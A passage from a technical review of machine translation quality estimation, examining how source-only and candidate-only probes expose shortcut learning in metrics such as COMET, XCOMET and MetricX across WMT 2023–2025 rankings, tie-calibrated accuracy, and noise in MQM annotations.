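Sun and colleagues recommended that new datasets include translation systems of varying quality, draw on documents from many fields, and use scores that reflect adequacy as well as fluency, such as DA. They then built one, MLQE, with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of six language pairs. Several annotators gave each translation a DA score. Translations were poorer for languages with little training data, such as Sinhala and Nepali, but each language pair still had only one translation system.

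A Chinese translation that rendered "figurehead" as "statue" shows why they preferred DA. It scores well on HTER because an editor needs to change only one word, but the annotators gave it 24 out of 100. An expanded version of the dataset, *MLQE-PE* (2020), added post-edits, so researchers could compare DA and HTER on the same translations.

For English–German, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the source alone predicted HTER with a correlation of 0.322 and DA with 0.196, so switching to DA reduced the problem but did not remove it. Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, examined the candidate translations in the same data.

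| Study | Data | Score | Half input | Half-input correlation | Full-input correlation | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | English–German | DA | Source | 0.196 | 0.381 | 51% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | English–German, extra training | DA | Source | 0.315 | 0.429 | 73% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Estonian–English | DA | Source | 0.602 | 0.767 | 78% |
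| Behnke and colleagues | English–German | DA | Candidate | 0.419 | 0.370 | 113% |
| Behnke and colleagues | English–German | HTER | Candidate | 0.456 | 0.473 | 96% |
| Behnke and colleagues | English–Chinese | DA | Candidate | 0.375 | 0.425 | 88% |
| Behnke and colleagues | English–Chinese | HTER | Candidate | 0.310 | 0.334 | 93% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained separate source-only models, using a different underlying language model from the full one. In the second row, both models were first trained on translations scored by COMET. The best source-only model reached 0.336, which is 88 percent of the full model's 0.381, but it had extra training that the 0.381 model lacked. When both had comparable extra training, the share was 73 percent.

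Behnke and colleagues instead deleted the source from the input of models that were already trained. Their percentages therefore describe how those models behave on an unusual input, not how well one could predict the scores from the candidate alone. The 113 percent may also be partly due to chance, since the full model's correlation varied by about 0.03 between training runs.

The effect was weaker for Romanian–English, where the full model reached 0.85 and deleting either text clearly reduced its performance. That dataset contains many fluent translations that are largely unrelated to the source, and a model can recognise those only by reading both texts. This supports the advice to include more adequacy errors.

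Direct assessment also relies on annotators to notice such errors. One of Behnke's team, a native German speaker, checked 1,000 English–German translations and found 145 that were fluent but did not preserve the meaning. The guidelines called for scores below 70 for these translations, but annotators had scored more than half of them higher. A model that predicts the scores from fluency therefore partly reproduces the annotators' mistake.

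These findings matter beyond quality estimation. According to Lavie and colleagues, MLQE-PE is part of the training data of both COMET-22 and CometKiwi.

### Tests with the wrong source

A half-input model shows what can be predicted from only one of the two texts. To test whether a full-input model detects mismatched texts, Sun and colleagues shuffled the sources in their test sets and set every HTER score to 1.0. They reported correlations between –0.036 and 0.047 and concluded that the models could not assess adequacy.

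This calculation is impossible as they describe it. If all human scores are 1.0, none of them differs from the mean, so the Pearson formula gives 0/0 however many mismatches a model detects. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they obtained their numbers, so the near-zero correlations are not evidence for their conclusion. The average predicted HTER would have been informative, because it should rise towards 1.0 if a model detects the mismatches.

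Huang and colleagues designed a version of the test in which the correlation is defined. They sorted the MLQE-PE test translations by human score and swapped the sources of neighbouring pairs, but kept each translation's original score. Every translation now had the wrong source, yet TransQuest's correlation rose from 0.370 to 0.486 for English–German DA scores and from 0.426 to 0.451 for English–Chinese.

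The rise is due to the sorting. Each new source came from a translation with almost the same score, so it was still a good indicator of quality, and may have been a more useful one than the original source. If each text provides an estimate that correlates with the score at 0.45, and both estimates contain the same error, their average also correlates at 0.45. If the errors are independent, which is more likely when the texts come from different pairs, the correlation rises to 0.58.

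The test shows that shortcuts alone can produce TransQuest's usual correlation, but it can't establish that the model ignores mismatches, because subtracting 40 points from the score of every mismatched pair would leave the correlation unchanged. Only average scores can reveal such a penalty, and Gain and colleagues found that a wrong source barely lowers COMET's average score.

Huang and colleagues also replaced each translation with its corrected version but kept the old score. Although all the translations were now good, the model retained about 84 percent of its correlation for English–German DA scores and 85 percent for English–Chinese. It was still predicting the quality of the original translations, which were no longer in its input.

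Tests with altered translations support the same conclusion. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) found that quality estimation models were insensitive to certain errors of meaning, and the 2025 WMT challenge sets showed that some metrics still rewarded fluent but irrelevant text.

### Recent translation systems

Half-input models can still partly predict human scores on newer data. On the WMT 2024 English–German translations, DiIanni and Deutsch report pooled correlations of 0.306 for the candidate-only probe and 0.246 for the reference-only probe. Squaring the reference-only correlation shows that at least 6 percent of the variance lay between sources, compared with at least 29 percent in the 2023 Chinese–English data.

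Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, tested source-only probes on output from dedicated translation models and large language models, including DeepSeek-R1. For each of 6,028 English sentences, they had nine French translations and a final version that human editors had produced from them. Within each system's output, the probes' Kendall correlation with COMET was between 0.30 and 0.46. Their correlation with TER, measured against the edited version and with the sign reversed so that higher means better, was between 0.05 and 0.16. Source length also had a clear link to COMET and almost none to TER.

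Marmonier and colleagues suspect that COMET has learned to give long sentences lower scores, and that the probes agree with it partly because both build on XLM-RoBERTa and share training data. The contrast with TER is suggestive, but TER divides the number of edits by sentence length, which removes some of the effect of length. The probes were also trained on DA and MQM scores, so a probe trained on editing effort might predict TER better.

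The newest test sets make low probe scores harder to interpret. For 2025, the WMT organisers used a source-only difficulty estimator to select challenging sources. This leaves out many easy sentences, so the remaining ones differ less in difficulty, which is what a source-only probe predicts. The probe's correlation would probably fall on such a test set even if metrics trained on older data relied on difficulty as much as before.

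## Entering the probes in a ranking of metrics

Researchers can also enter a probe in a competition with existing metrics. This tests the competition more than any single metric. A source-only probe gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so if it finishes near the top, the ranking must reward something other than judging translations. Perrella and colleagues tried this with the metrics submitted to WMT in 2023, and WMT's organisers included probes in 2024 and 2025.

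### The 2023 results, pooled and within sources

WMT's 2023 ranking relied partly on pooled Pearson correlation. Perrella and colleagues recalculated it within sources for all three language pairs:

| | Chinese–English, pooled | Within source | English–German, pooled | Within source | Hebrew–English, pooled | Within source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.695 | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
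| Candidate-only probe | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.561 | 0.396 | 0.339 | 0.104 |
| Source-only probe | 0.540 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.334 | 0 |
| Reference-only probe | 0.506 | 0 | 0.464 | 0 | 0.301 | 0 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.482 | 0.401 | 0.431 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.508 | 0.401 | 0.421 |
| prismSrc | 0.223 | 0.078 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| chrF | 0.063 | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.336 | 0.221 | 0.308 |

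On the pooled Chinese–English data, all three probes beat both COMET and GEMBA-MQM. Only four entries beat the candidate-only probe, and all four were XCOMET or MetricX models. Choosing a metric by this ranking would therefore mean preferring a model that never sees the translation to GEMBA-MQM.

When translations are grouped by source, the source-only and reference-only probes necessarily fall to zero, and the candidate-only probe falls to 0.201, about level with BLEU. GEMBA-MQM's correlation barely changes, but it rises from the middle of the ranking to a tie for first because the correlations of most entries above it fall so much. Grouping by system instead raises the source-only probe to 0.561 and lowers GEMBA-MQM to 0.378.

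The fall from pooled to within-source correlation is only a rough measure of how much a metric gained from shortcuts, because grouping by source also removes differences between sources that hurt the metric. For example, chrF's correlation rises with grouping on all three language pairs. This is probably because some sentences allow many correct wordings and others only a few, so equally good translations of different sentences can overlap with their references to very different degrees. Grouping removes this difference because translations of the same sentence are compared with the same reference.

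The results are less striking in the other two language pairs. The source-only probe beats COMET but not GEMBA-MQM in English–German, and loses to both in Hebrew–English. GEMBA-MQM's loss in Chinese–English depends on using Pearson correlation. Under pooled Kendall correlation, it beats every probe in all three language pairs, and in Chinese–English it reaches 0.457 against 0.404 for the candidate-only probe. COMET still loses to the source-only probe in Chinese–English under Kendall, with 0.333 against 0.397.

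COMET lost partly because of its training data. The probes had been trained on MQM scores, the kind of score they had to predict in the test, and COMET had not. The MQM data released before 2023 covered Chinese–English and English–German but not Hebrew–English, the only pair where COMET beat all the probes.

### The prismSrc puzzle

The probes also helped to explain an odd result from 2023. The metric prismSrc, which was not fitted to human scores, uses a translation model to calculate how probable the candidate is, given the source. The organisers noticed that it agreed moderately with annotators at the segment level but correlated negatively with them at the system level, meaning it tended to prefer the worse systems.

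In English–German, prismSrc had a pooled correlation of 0.425, almost as high as COMET's 0.432. Among translations of the same source, its correlation was only 0.102, lower than the 0.124 of Random-sysname, a baseline that receives only the name of the translation system and otherwise scores at random. Most of prismSrc's agreement with annotators therefore came from comparing translations of different sources, which doesn't help at the system level.

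A plausible explanation is that translation models assign higher probabilities to translations of easy sentences. The scores from prismSrc would then reflect the difficulty of the source, even though the metric was not trained on human scores. A non-learned metric can therefore also benefit from pooling.

### Pairwise accuracy and its floor

The other half of the 2023 segment-level ranking used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, which already compared only translations of the same source. With C, D, H and M as in the Kendall formula, and T for the pairs tied in both the human and the metric scores, the accuracy is

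accuracy = (C + T) / (C + D + H + M + T)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Metrics such as COMET almost never produce exact ties, so the organisers count score differences of up to ε as ties. For each metric, they choose the ε that gives the highest accuracy on the test set itself.

Perrella and colleagues work through the accuracy formula with four translations that have metric scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 and human scores of 5, 3, 5 and 5. Applying the thresholds to the same numbers shows what calibration does:

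| ε | Pairs the metric gets right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First above second; third and fourth tied | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Third and fourth tied | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 0.2 | First, third and fourth all tied | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Calibration sets the threshold at 0.2, which makes all four translations count as tied. The metric's Kendall correlation is –0.26, but its accuracy is still 0.50 because half of the pairs are tied in the human scores.

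A source-only probe produces this outcome at any threshold. It ties every pair, so C, D and H are zero and its accuracy is T / (M + T), the share of pairs that the annotators tied. The 2023 figures match:

| | Human ties | Source-only accuracy | Random-sysname | Candidate-only accuracy | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 24.03% | 0.240 | 0.381 | 0.473 | 0.543 |
| English–German | 23.11% | 0.231 | 0.409 | 0.562 | 0.604 |
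| Hebrew–English | 42.84% | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.483 | 0.586 |

Because a large enough ε ties everything, any calibrated metric can reach this accuracy. The source-only probe therefore marks the floor of the measure.

Random guessing can score above the floor. If h is the share of pairs that humans tied, a metric that orders translations at random and never ties them gets half of the remaining pairs right, or (1 – h)/2. This is higher than the floor, h, whenever fewer than a third of the pairs are ties. In Chinese–English it is 0.38, almost exactly Random-sysname's score. The candidate-only probe's 0.473 is much further above the floor of 0.240 than above 0.38. In Hebrew–English, tying everything beats guessing, so calibration brings Random-sysname to the floor.

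Perrella and colleagues averaged the two statistics over the three language pairs, as the 2023 ranking did at the segment level. The source-only probe scored 0.512, near the bottom, because its low accuracies offset its high pooled correlations. The candidate-only probe scored 0.626 and ranked tenth, just ahead of COMET and another learned metric, BLEURT-20, which both scored 0.622.

Calibration is also biased against metrics with coarse scores, because it can turn small differences into ties but cannot break ties that a metric has already produced. One such metric is GEMBA-MQM, which adds up whole penalty points. Perrella and colleagues demonstrated the bias by adding random noise to each score in a copy of GEMBA-MQM. The noise was too small to reverse the order of two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. This should not improve a metric's result under a fair measure, yet the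 noisy copy clearly beat the original when few human scores were tied. With all human ties removed from the Chinese–English data, the copy would have come second among the metrics they compared, and GEMBA-MQM second to last.

Choosing ε on separate data does not solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues chose it on a fifth of the test set and found that the ranking changed with the share of ties in that fifth. They still prefer separate data because the test set's own share of ties then does not determine the threshold.

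### The 2024 ranking

In 2024, Freitag and colleagues dropped Pearson correlation from the official ranking because people use metrics mainly for ranking. The official ranking averaged two scores for each of three language pairs, calibrated accuracy within sources and soft pairwise accuracy at the system level. Soft pairwise accuracy measures how closely human and metric scores agree on the strength of the evidence that one system is better than another. For each pair of systems, it takes one p-value for the difference in human scores and another for the difference in metric scores, then subtracts the gap between the two p-values from 1.

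The source-only and reference-only probes each averaged 0.513 and shared last place with one other metric. The candidate-only probe averaged 0.650, ahead of CometKiwi, which also sees the source and averaged 0.640. The organisers put these two in the same significance group, so their order may be due to chance. YiSi-1, BERTScore, chrF and BLEU were in lower groups.

The segment-level accuracies were as follows:

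| | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric | 0.542 | 0.689 | 0.561 |
| Candidate-only probe | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.481 |
| COMET-22 | 0.482 | 0.683 | 0.496 |
| CometKiwi | 0.467 | 0.684 | 0.490 |
| Source-only probe | 0.429 | 0.680 | 0.435 |

All three floors are above one third, so a metric could also get these scores by guessing. In English–German, the candidate-only probe covers 78 percent of the distance from the floor to the best metric, and COMET-22 covers 47 percent. The probe also beats the prompted judge GEMBA-ESA, which scores 0.507.

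Training data matter here too. The probe beat COMET-22 only in English–German, the one language pair of the three with MQM scores to train on. A better comparison is with XCOMET-QE, which takes the source as well as the candidate as input and also had MQM training data. It scored 0.520, only 0.003 more than the probe. In Japanese–Chinese, the probe covers only 37 percent of the distance to the best metric.

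In English–Spanish, the best metric is only 0.009 above the floor. The translations were so good that annotators tied 68 percent of the pairs, mostly because neither translation had an error. An accuracy of 0.689 is therefore barely better than giving every translation the same score, even though it is well above the 0.542 for English–German. A reader could easily miss this without the source-only probe in the ranking. Because the range is so narrow, the English–Spanish segments also had almost no influence on the overall ranking.

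### Why grouping leaves the candidate-only signal

Grouping by source removes the effect of anything the translations of a sentence share, such as its difficulty, subject and names. The candidate-only probe can still use the differences between the translations.

Some of these differences are legitimate evidence, such as broken grammar or a text in the wrong language. In 2025, several systems translated English into a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric detected catastrophic translations, which annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that a metric flags with the share of its flags that are correct. For Bhojpuri, the candidate-only probe reached 54 percent, compared with 39 percent for GPT-4.1 and 18 percent for the source-only probe. A second human annotator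 reached 78 percent.

Other differences are shortcuts. If a system has a recognisable style, a probe can learn how good that system usually is and score its translations accordingly. In the named-entity example from the first section, systems A, B and C had average human scores of 81.7, 75 and 73.3. A probe that recognised each system and predicted its average, without checking the translations for errors, would have a within-source correlation of 0.63.

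Grouping by system would cancel this shortcut but bring back the ones based on source difficulty. A researcher can remove both kinds by subtracting the source's average and the system's average from every metric and annotator score before calculating the correlation. In the example, the probe that counts names and the probe that recognises systems would then each give every output the same score, so neither could correlate with the annotators' scores. Fluency would still affect the correlation wherever a system's output is unusually good or bad for that system and that sentence.

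The same reasoning explains how a candidate-only probe can rank whole systems. In 2024, its soft pairwise accuracy was 0.822 for English–German, above GEMBA-ESA's 0.793, but only 0.610 for Japanese–Chinese, where GEMBA-ESA scored 0.908. Source difficulty is the same for every system, so it cannot account for the English–German result. The probe must have picked up differences in the writing, but we can't tell from the score alone whether these were errors of fluency or the style of certain systems.

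### The 2025 ranking

Lavie and colleagues included the candidate-only probe and a newer source-only probe as official baselines in 2025, but no reference-only probe. The averages below cover the 14 language pairs with references:

| | Overall | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.669 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| COMET-22 | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Claude 4 | 0.593 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
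| Candidate-only probe | 0.533 | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | 0.505 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only probe | 0.351 | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The source-only probe ranked low, but the candidate-only probe again beat CometKiwi at both levels. It also beat CometKiwi on the two language pairs without references, by 0.542 to 0.501 overall. The organisers were nevertheless satisfied that the probes ranked low.

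At the segment level, the candidate-only probe also beat GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, but probably because the judges' scores contained many ties. In English–Czech, Claude 4 was among the best at the system level with 0.880, yet its segment-level accuracy was 0.281. Annotators rarely tied two translations there, so random guessing without ties would have given about 0.47. A judge that ranks systems so well is unlikely to put most translations in the wrong order, so ties are the likely cause. The organisers had asked the language models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and a model that keeps returning the same few numbers produces many ties that calibration cannot break. Lavie and colleagues leave open why language models do poorly at the segment level, but a simple check, based on Perrella and colleagues' noisy copies, would be to add a little noise to the judges' scores and recalculate the accuracy.

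The source-only probe did not have the lowest score in 2025. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.176 at the segment level, below the probe's 0.193. In English–Korean, eight entries had an accuracy of exactly 0.456, presumably the share of human ties, while the probe had 0.460. The probe's scores for translations of the same source may have differed by tiny rounding errors, which would break some ties. Rounding the scores before calculating the accuracy would prevent this.

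Lavie and colleagues also recomputed the scores without the translation systems that developers had likely tuned to score well on automatic metrics. The candidate-only probe's system-level score rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest gain of any entry. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF hardly changed. Probably no one had tuned a system to score well on the probe. More likely, tuning a system on metrics like COMET produces text that the probe overrates too, which would mean that the metrics give higher scores for something visible in the candidate alone.

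### The costs of grouping

In 2023, each within-source correlation used only 15 translations for Chinese–English, 13 for Hebrew–English and 12 for English–German, going by Perrella and colleagues' counts of pairs. With 12 translations and a true correlation of 0.4, the estimated correlation for a single source has a standard error of about 0.25.

Averaging over hundreds of sources reduces this noise but doesn't make up for the small number of systems. For example, Random-sysname had a within-source correlation of 0.124 in English–German because its random preferences happened to favour some of the better systems. The same 12 systems translated every source, so this coincidence recurred throughout the test set. Perrella and colleagues recommend studying how stable the rankings are when the number of systems changes.

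Grouping by source also makes it harder to tell metrics apart. In Chinese–English, the number of significance groups fell from 24 when Pearson correlation was pooled to 14 when it was computed within sources. A metric's group number can therefore improve even as its rank drops. Under Kendall correlation in English–German, for example, the candidate-only probe moved from group 5 to group 4 but fell from 8th to 17th place.

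Perrella and colleagues also accept that a ranking should test whether scores are comparable across sentences. Grouping prevents this, and they leave a fair way of testing it to future work. Comparability matters for one of WMT's 2026 tasks, detecting segments without errors. A metric must judge each translation separately, and the source's difficulty is again a useful clue because easy sentences are more likely to have flawless translations. A source-only probe would be a good baseline for this task, since a metric that barely beats it may be recognising easy sentences instead of checking for errors.

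## Checking the probes against metrics not trained on human scores

A source-only probe can outrank good metrics, but its rank does not show whether the metrics above it rely on the same patterns. Correlating the probe's scores with each metric's scores for the same translations tests this more directly. If a metric has learned from human scores which source sentences tend to be translated badly, and gives their translations lower scores for that reason, its scores should resemble the probe's. Metrics not trained on human scores serve as the control, because they could not have learned this from those scores and should therefore resemble the probe less.

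Perrella and colleagues ran this test on the WMT 2023 data, using pooled Pearson correlation. These are the results for Chinese–English, where "QE" marks versions that do not use the reference:

| Metric | Fitted to human scores | Correlation with annotators | Correlation with source-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | Yes | 0.650 | 0.750 |
| XCOMET-QE-Ensemble | Yes | 0.647 | 0.736 |
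| MetricX-23-QE | Yes | 0.647 | 0.712 |
| MetricX-23 | Yes | 0.625 | 0.690 |
| CometKiwi | Yes | 0.442 | Moderate |
| COMET | Yes | 0.396 | Moderate |
| GEMBA-MQM | No | 0.449 | Lower than the leading learned metrics |
| BLEU | No | 0.119 | Almost none |
| chrF | No | 0.063 | Almost none |

The top four metrics' scores agree more closely with those of a probe that is not given the translation than with the human scores they were trained to predict. This is what one would expect if the metrics had learned the probe's shortcuts, but it could have other causes.

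### What correlation to expect

Even a perfect metric would correlate with the probe, because hard sentences get worse translations on average and an accurate metric will tend to score those translations lower. The probe's correlation with the human scores is 0.540, so a metric that reproduced those scores exactly would also have a correlation of 0.540 with the probe. That figure, rather than zero, is the baseline for judging XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation of 0.750.

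For the same reason, the results for BLEU and chrF are weak evidence. If a metric and a probe are related only because both follow the human scores, their expected correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with those scores. For BLEU this is 0.119 × 0.540, or 0.06, and for chrF it is 0.03. Both metrics would therefore have almost no correlation with the probe whether or not it had learned shortcuts. Even in English–German, where chrF does better, the product is only 0.11.

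GEMBA-MQM is a better control because it agrees with the annotators reasonably well, so a low correlation with the probe would be informative. But comparing it with XCOMET-Ensemble is still not quite fair, because its Pearson correlation with the annotators is 0.449 and XCOMET-Ensemble's is 0.650. GEMBA-MQM would therefore be expected to correlate less with the probe even if neither metric used a shortcut.

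A fairer comparison pairs a learned metric with one that was not fitted to human scores but agrees with the annotators equally well. The 2023 results contain several such pairs:

| Language pair | Learned metric | Correlation with annotators | Control | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | CometKiwi | 0.442 | GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 |
| English–German | BLEURT-20 | 0.484 | GEMBA-MQM | 0.502 |
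| Hebrew–English | COMET | 0.401 | GEMBA-MQM | 0.401 |
| Hebrew–English | COMET | 0.401 | YiSi-1 | 0.395 |

If the learned metric in a pair correlates clearly more with the probe, the reason can't be better agreement with annotators. Another option is Kendall correlation, under which GEMBA-MQM and XCOMET-Ensemble agree with the Chinese–English annotators almost equally well, at 0.457 and 0.473. Perrella and colleagues compared the metrics with the probes only by Pearson correlation, which may understate GEMBA-MQM's agreement with the probe because GEMBA-MQM's scores are coarse and include some extreme values.

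A low correlation suggests that a metric does not use the probe's patterns, but a high one does not show that the metric learned them from human scores. The prismSrc results suggested that a metric can reflect source difficulty without being fitted to human scores. GPT-4, the model behind GEMBA-MQM, may likewise tend to predict errors in complicated sentences.

### Agreement beyond the human scores

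XCOMET-Ensemble and the probe both correlate with the human scores, which accounts for some of their agreement with each other. A partial correlation removes this part. Let a be the probe's correlation with the human scores, b the metric's correlation with the human scores, and c the correlation between probe and metric. The partial correlation is

partial r = ( c – ab ) / √( (1 – a²)(1 – b²) )

For XCOMET-Ensemble, a is 0.540, b is 0.650 and c is 0.750. The product ab is 0.351, so the numerator is 0.399. The denominator is √(0.708 × 0.578), or 0.640, which gives a partial correlation of 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.60 for XCOMET-QE-Ensemble, 0.57 for MetricX-23-QE and 0.54 for MetricX-23.

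The partial correlation measures, roughly, how strongly the metric and the probe agree among translations that received the same human score. For example, among translations in which the annotators found no errors, a partial correlation of 0.62 suggests that XCOMET-Ensemble still tends to give lower scores to those whose sources the probe rates as hard. If the annotators were right about these translations, the lower scores are unjustified.

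### Noise in the human scores

The annotators may have made mistakes, so holding their scores constant does not necessarily hold translation quality constant. Suppose an annotator overlooks two errors in the translation of a hard sentence. XCOMET-Ensemble detects them and gives a low score. The probe also gives a low score, but only because it predicts low scores for hard sentences. The metric and the probe then agree with each other and disagree with the annotator, even though the metric scored the translation correctly.

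To see how much noise this explanation needs, write each human score y as the sum of the true quality q and an error e that is unrelated to anything else:

y = q + e

The reliability ρ of the human scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, Var(q) / Var(y). It is also the correlation one would expect between two independent sets of annotations for the same translations. Noise reduces any correlation with the human scores by a factor of √ρ, so for the probe g

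r(g, y) = r(g, q) × √ρ

If XCOMET-Ensemble measured true quality perfectly, the probe's correlation with true quality would be 0.750, and noise would have reduced it to 0.540. Then √ρ would be 0.540 / 0.750 = 0.72, and ρ would be about 0.52. Noise alone could therefore explain the gap only if it made up nearly half of the variance in the human scores.

Even that is slightly too generous, because a perfect metric would have a correlation of 0.72 with the human scores, and XCOMET-Ensemble's is 0.650. Suppose instead that the metric makes errors, but that these are unrelated to the probe's scores. The correlation between metric and probe is then the product of their correlations with true quality:

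c = ( a / √ρ ) × ( b / √ρ ) = ab / ρ

Solving for ρ gives 0.351 / 0.750, or 0.47. For the other three leading metrics, ρ would have to be between 0.47 and 0.49. At a reliability of 0.47, XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation with true quality would be 0.95, and the probe's would be 0.79.

If the scores are more reliable than this, some of the agreement between XCOMET-Ensemble and the probe remains after accounting for true quality:

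| Reliability of the human scores | Partial correlation given true quality |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.47 | About 0 |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how reliable MQM scores are, and the evidence raises doubts about that. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) measured agreement between MQM annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At the segment level, kappa was 0.208 and 0.230 for WMT's English–German data from 2020 and 2021. On newly annotated data, it was 0.257 for Chinese–English and 0.544 for English–Chinese. These figures can't be used directly as ρ, because kappa in its usual form treats scores of –1 and –2 as a complete disagreement, so it can be low even if the scores correlate well.

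Other studies found a good deal of noise too. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) repeated an MQM annotation of WMT data and found that MQM annotators agreed with each other less than ESA annotators did. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in annotation software and document order between the two MQM runs. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that MQM annotators are inconsistent in marking errors shared by two translations of a sentence, probably because they don't compare the translations directly. *Beyond Correlation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) reports notably low agreement between MQM scores and a variant of DA, so the annotation method matters as well as the annotator.

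*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) treated human annotators as metrics and compared both with other annotators' scores. The humans did not consistently beat the best metrics. If a second annotator did only as well as XCOMET-Ensemble on the 2023 Chinese–English data, the reliability would be about 0.65, which would leave a partial correlation of 0.48, or less if the annotator did worse. Noise therefore probably explains a substantial part of the excess agreement and could explain most of it.

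The best way to settle this would be to have other annotators score the same translations and use the correlation between the two sets of scores as ρ. A second check needs no new annotation. Because the probe gives only one score per source, a researcher can average the human scores over all 15 translations of each source, do the same for the metric's scores, and correlate each set of averages with the probe's scores. Averaging removes most of the noise that differs from one translation to the next. If the probe still agreed much more with the metric than with the annotators, this kind of noise could not be the reason.

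There is a hint that such noise plays a role. By the ceiling formula for source-only probes, at least 56 percent (0.750²) of the variance in XCOMET-Ensemble's scores lies between sources, compared with at least 29 percent for the human scores. Careless annotator errors would lower the human share by adding variance within sources, but the gap could also arise because the metric is too sensitive to source difficulty, which would raise its share. Averaging helps separate these two explanations, although it can't remove the effect of a strict annotator who scored every translation of a source.

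### Shared models and training data

Perrella and colleagues point out another possible reason for the high correlations. Their probes and the leading metrics are all neural networks trained to minimise squared error, largely on the same WMT scores, so they may make similar mistakes.

The scores the metrics were trained on probably explain this difference better than their underlying language models do. MetricX-23 and XCOMET were trained on MQM scores, as the probes were, while COMET was trained only on DA scores. COMET correlates only moderately with the probes even though it also builds on XLM-RoBERTa large, whereas MetricX-23 builds on a different model, mT5, and reaches a correlation of 0.690.

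Shared training data may explain why a probe and a metric agree, but the metric can still be using a shortcut it learned from that data. Suppose the annotators of the training data were unusually strict with sports news, and both the probe and the metric learned to give such texts lower scores. The metric would then be using a shortcut, even if the annotators of the test data were not strict about sports. Its agreement with the probe would reveal that shortcut, which is what the test is designed to do.

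The training objective deserves a closer look, because it leads to a high correlation by itself. Imagine that both models are as good as squared-error training can make them. The probe g predicts the average human score for each source, and the metric f predicts the average human score for each combination of texts. Averaging f over all translations of a source then gives g, so the covariance of g and f is simply the variance of g. It follows that

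r(g, f) = SD(g) / SD(f) = r(g, y) / r(f, y)

The expected correlation between probe and metric is thus the retained share, the ratio used earlier to compare half-input and full-input models. For XCOMET-Ensemble, this ratio is 0.540 / 0.650, or 0.83. The observed correlation of 0.750 is lower, so it is not surprisingly high for a metric trained this way.

This result fits two different situations. The metric might find every error and disagree with the annotators only because their scores are noisy. Or the annotators might be reliable, while the metric misses many errors and relies instead on how well similar sentences are usually translated. Both situations would produce a correlation of 0.83, so we cannot use the correlation between a probe and a metric to tell them apart without knowing something about how reliable the human scores are.

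A researcher could reduce the overlap by building the probe on a different language model and training it on scores from years or annotators that the metric's training data did not include. A high correlation would then be harder to attribute to mistakes that similar models share, though the question of noise would remain.

### French translations and editing effort

One can also avoid annotators' ratings altogether and check the probes against the amount of editing a translation needs. The English–French study by Marmonier and colleagues allows this check. The source-only probes' Kendall correlation was 0.30 to 0.46 with COMET but only –0.05 to –0.16 with TER. (The negative sign is the expected one, since a lower TER is better.)

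The data came from a real translation project and covered 6,028 sentences from Wikipedia articles. Each sentence had nine translations, four from dedicated translation models, four from different setups of Llama 4 Scout and one from DeepSeek-R1. Two native French speakers saw all nine side by side, chose one to edit and often borrowed from the others. Marmonier and colleagues then compared every translation with the edited version.

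The contrast between COMET and TER also appeared outside the neural probes. The height of a sentence's grammatical tree, a simple measure of structural complexity, correlated with COMET at –0.17 to –0.24 and almost not at all with TER. Marmonier and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced TER with chrF. COMET thus seems to follow features of the source that have little to do with how far a translation is from the edited version, and Marmonier and colleagues suspect a bias against long sentences.

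As with BLEU, the probes' low correlation with TER means less if nothing else predicts TER well either. Marmonier and colleagues also tested the quality estimation version of MetricX-24, which reads the translation as well as the source. Its average correlation with TER was 0.20 for the dedicated translation models and 0.15 for the language models. (A positive correlation is expected, since lower is better for both MetricX and TER.) The source-only probes' strongest correlation with TER was close to this, at 0.16 in absolute value. CometKiwi's correlation with COMET averaged 0.49 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 to 0.46 for the probes. The probes and the quality estimation metrics both do much worse on TER than on COMET, so the probes' drop can't be due only to shortcuts that they share with COMET.

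TER also slightly reflects source difficulty. Marmonier and colleagues had a small translation model, NLLB-600M, translate each sentence, and measured how low a probability it assigned to its own translation. This measure had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with TER for most of the nine sets of translations, including those by much larger models. It isn't fitted to human scores, yet it predicts editing effort about as well as the probes do at their best. Some sentences do seem harder for most systems, though less so than COMET's scores suggest.

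TER has several weaknesses as a check on the probes:

- **It depends on one edited version.** A correct translation with different wording counts as needing edits. The translation that the editors chose to start from has an advantage, as Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1 had an average TER of 12.4, against 26 to 33 for the others. It may simply have been the best system, but some of the gap probably arose because editors often started from its text.
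- **It ignores how serious an error is.** Replacing one word counts the same whether the word was a small flaw of style or reversed the meaning. Annotators who use MQM penalise these very differently.
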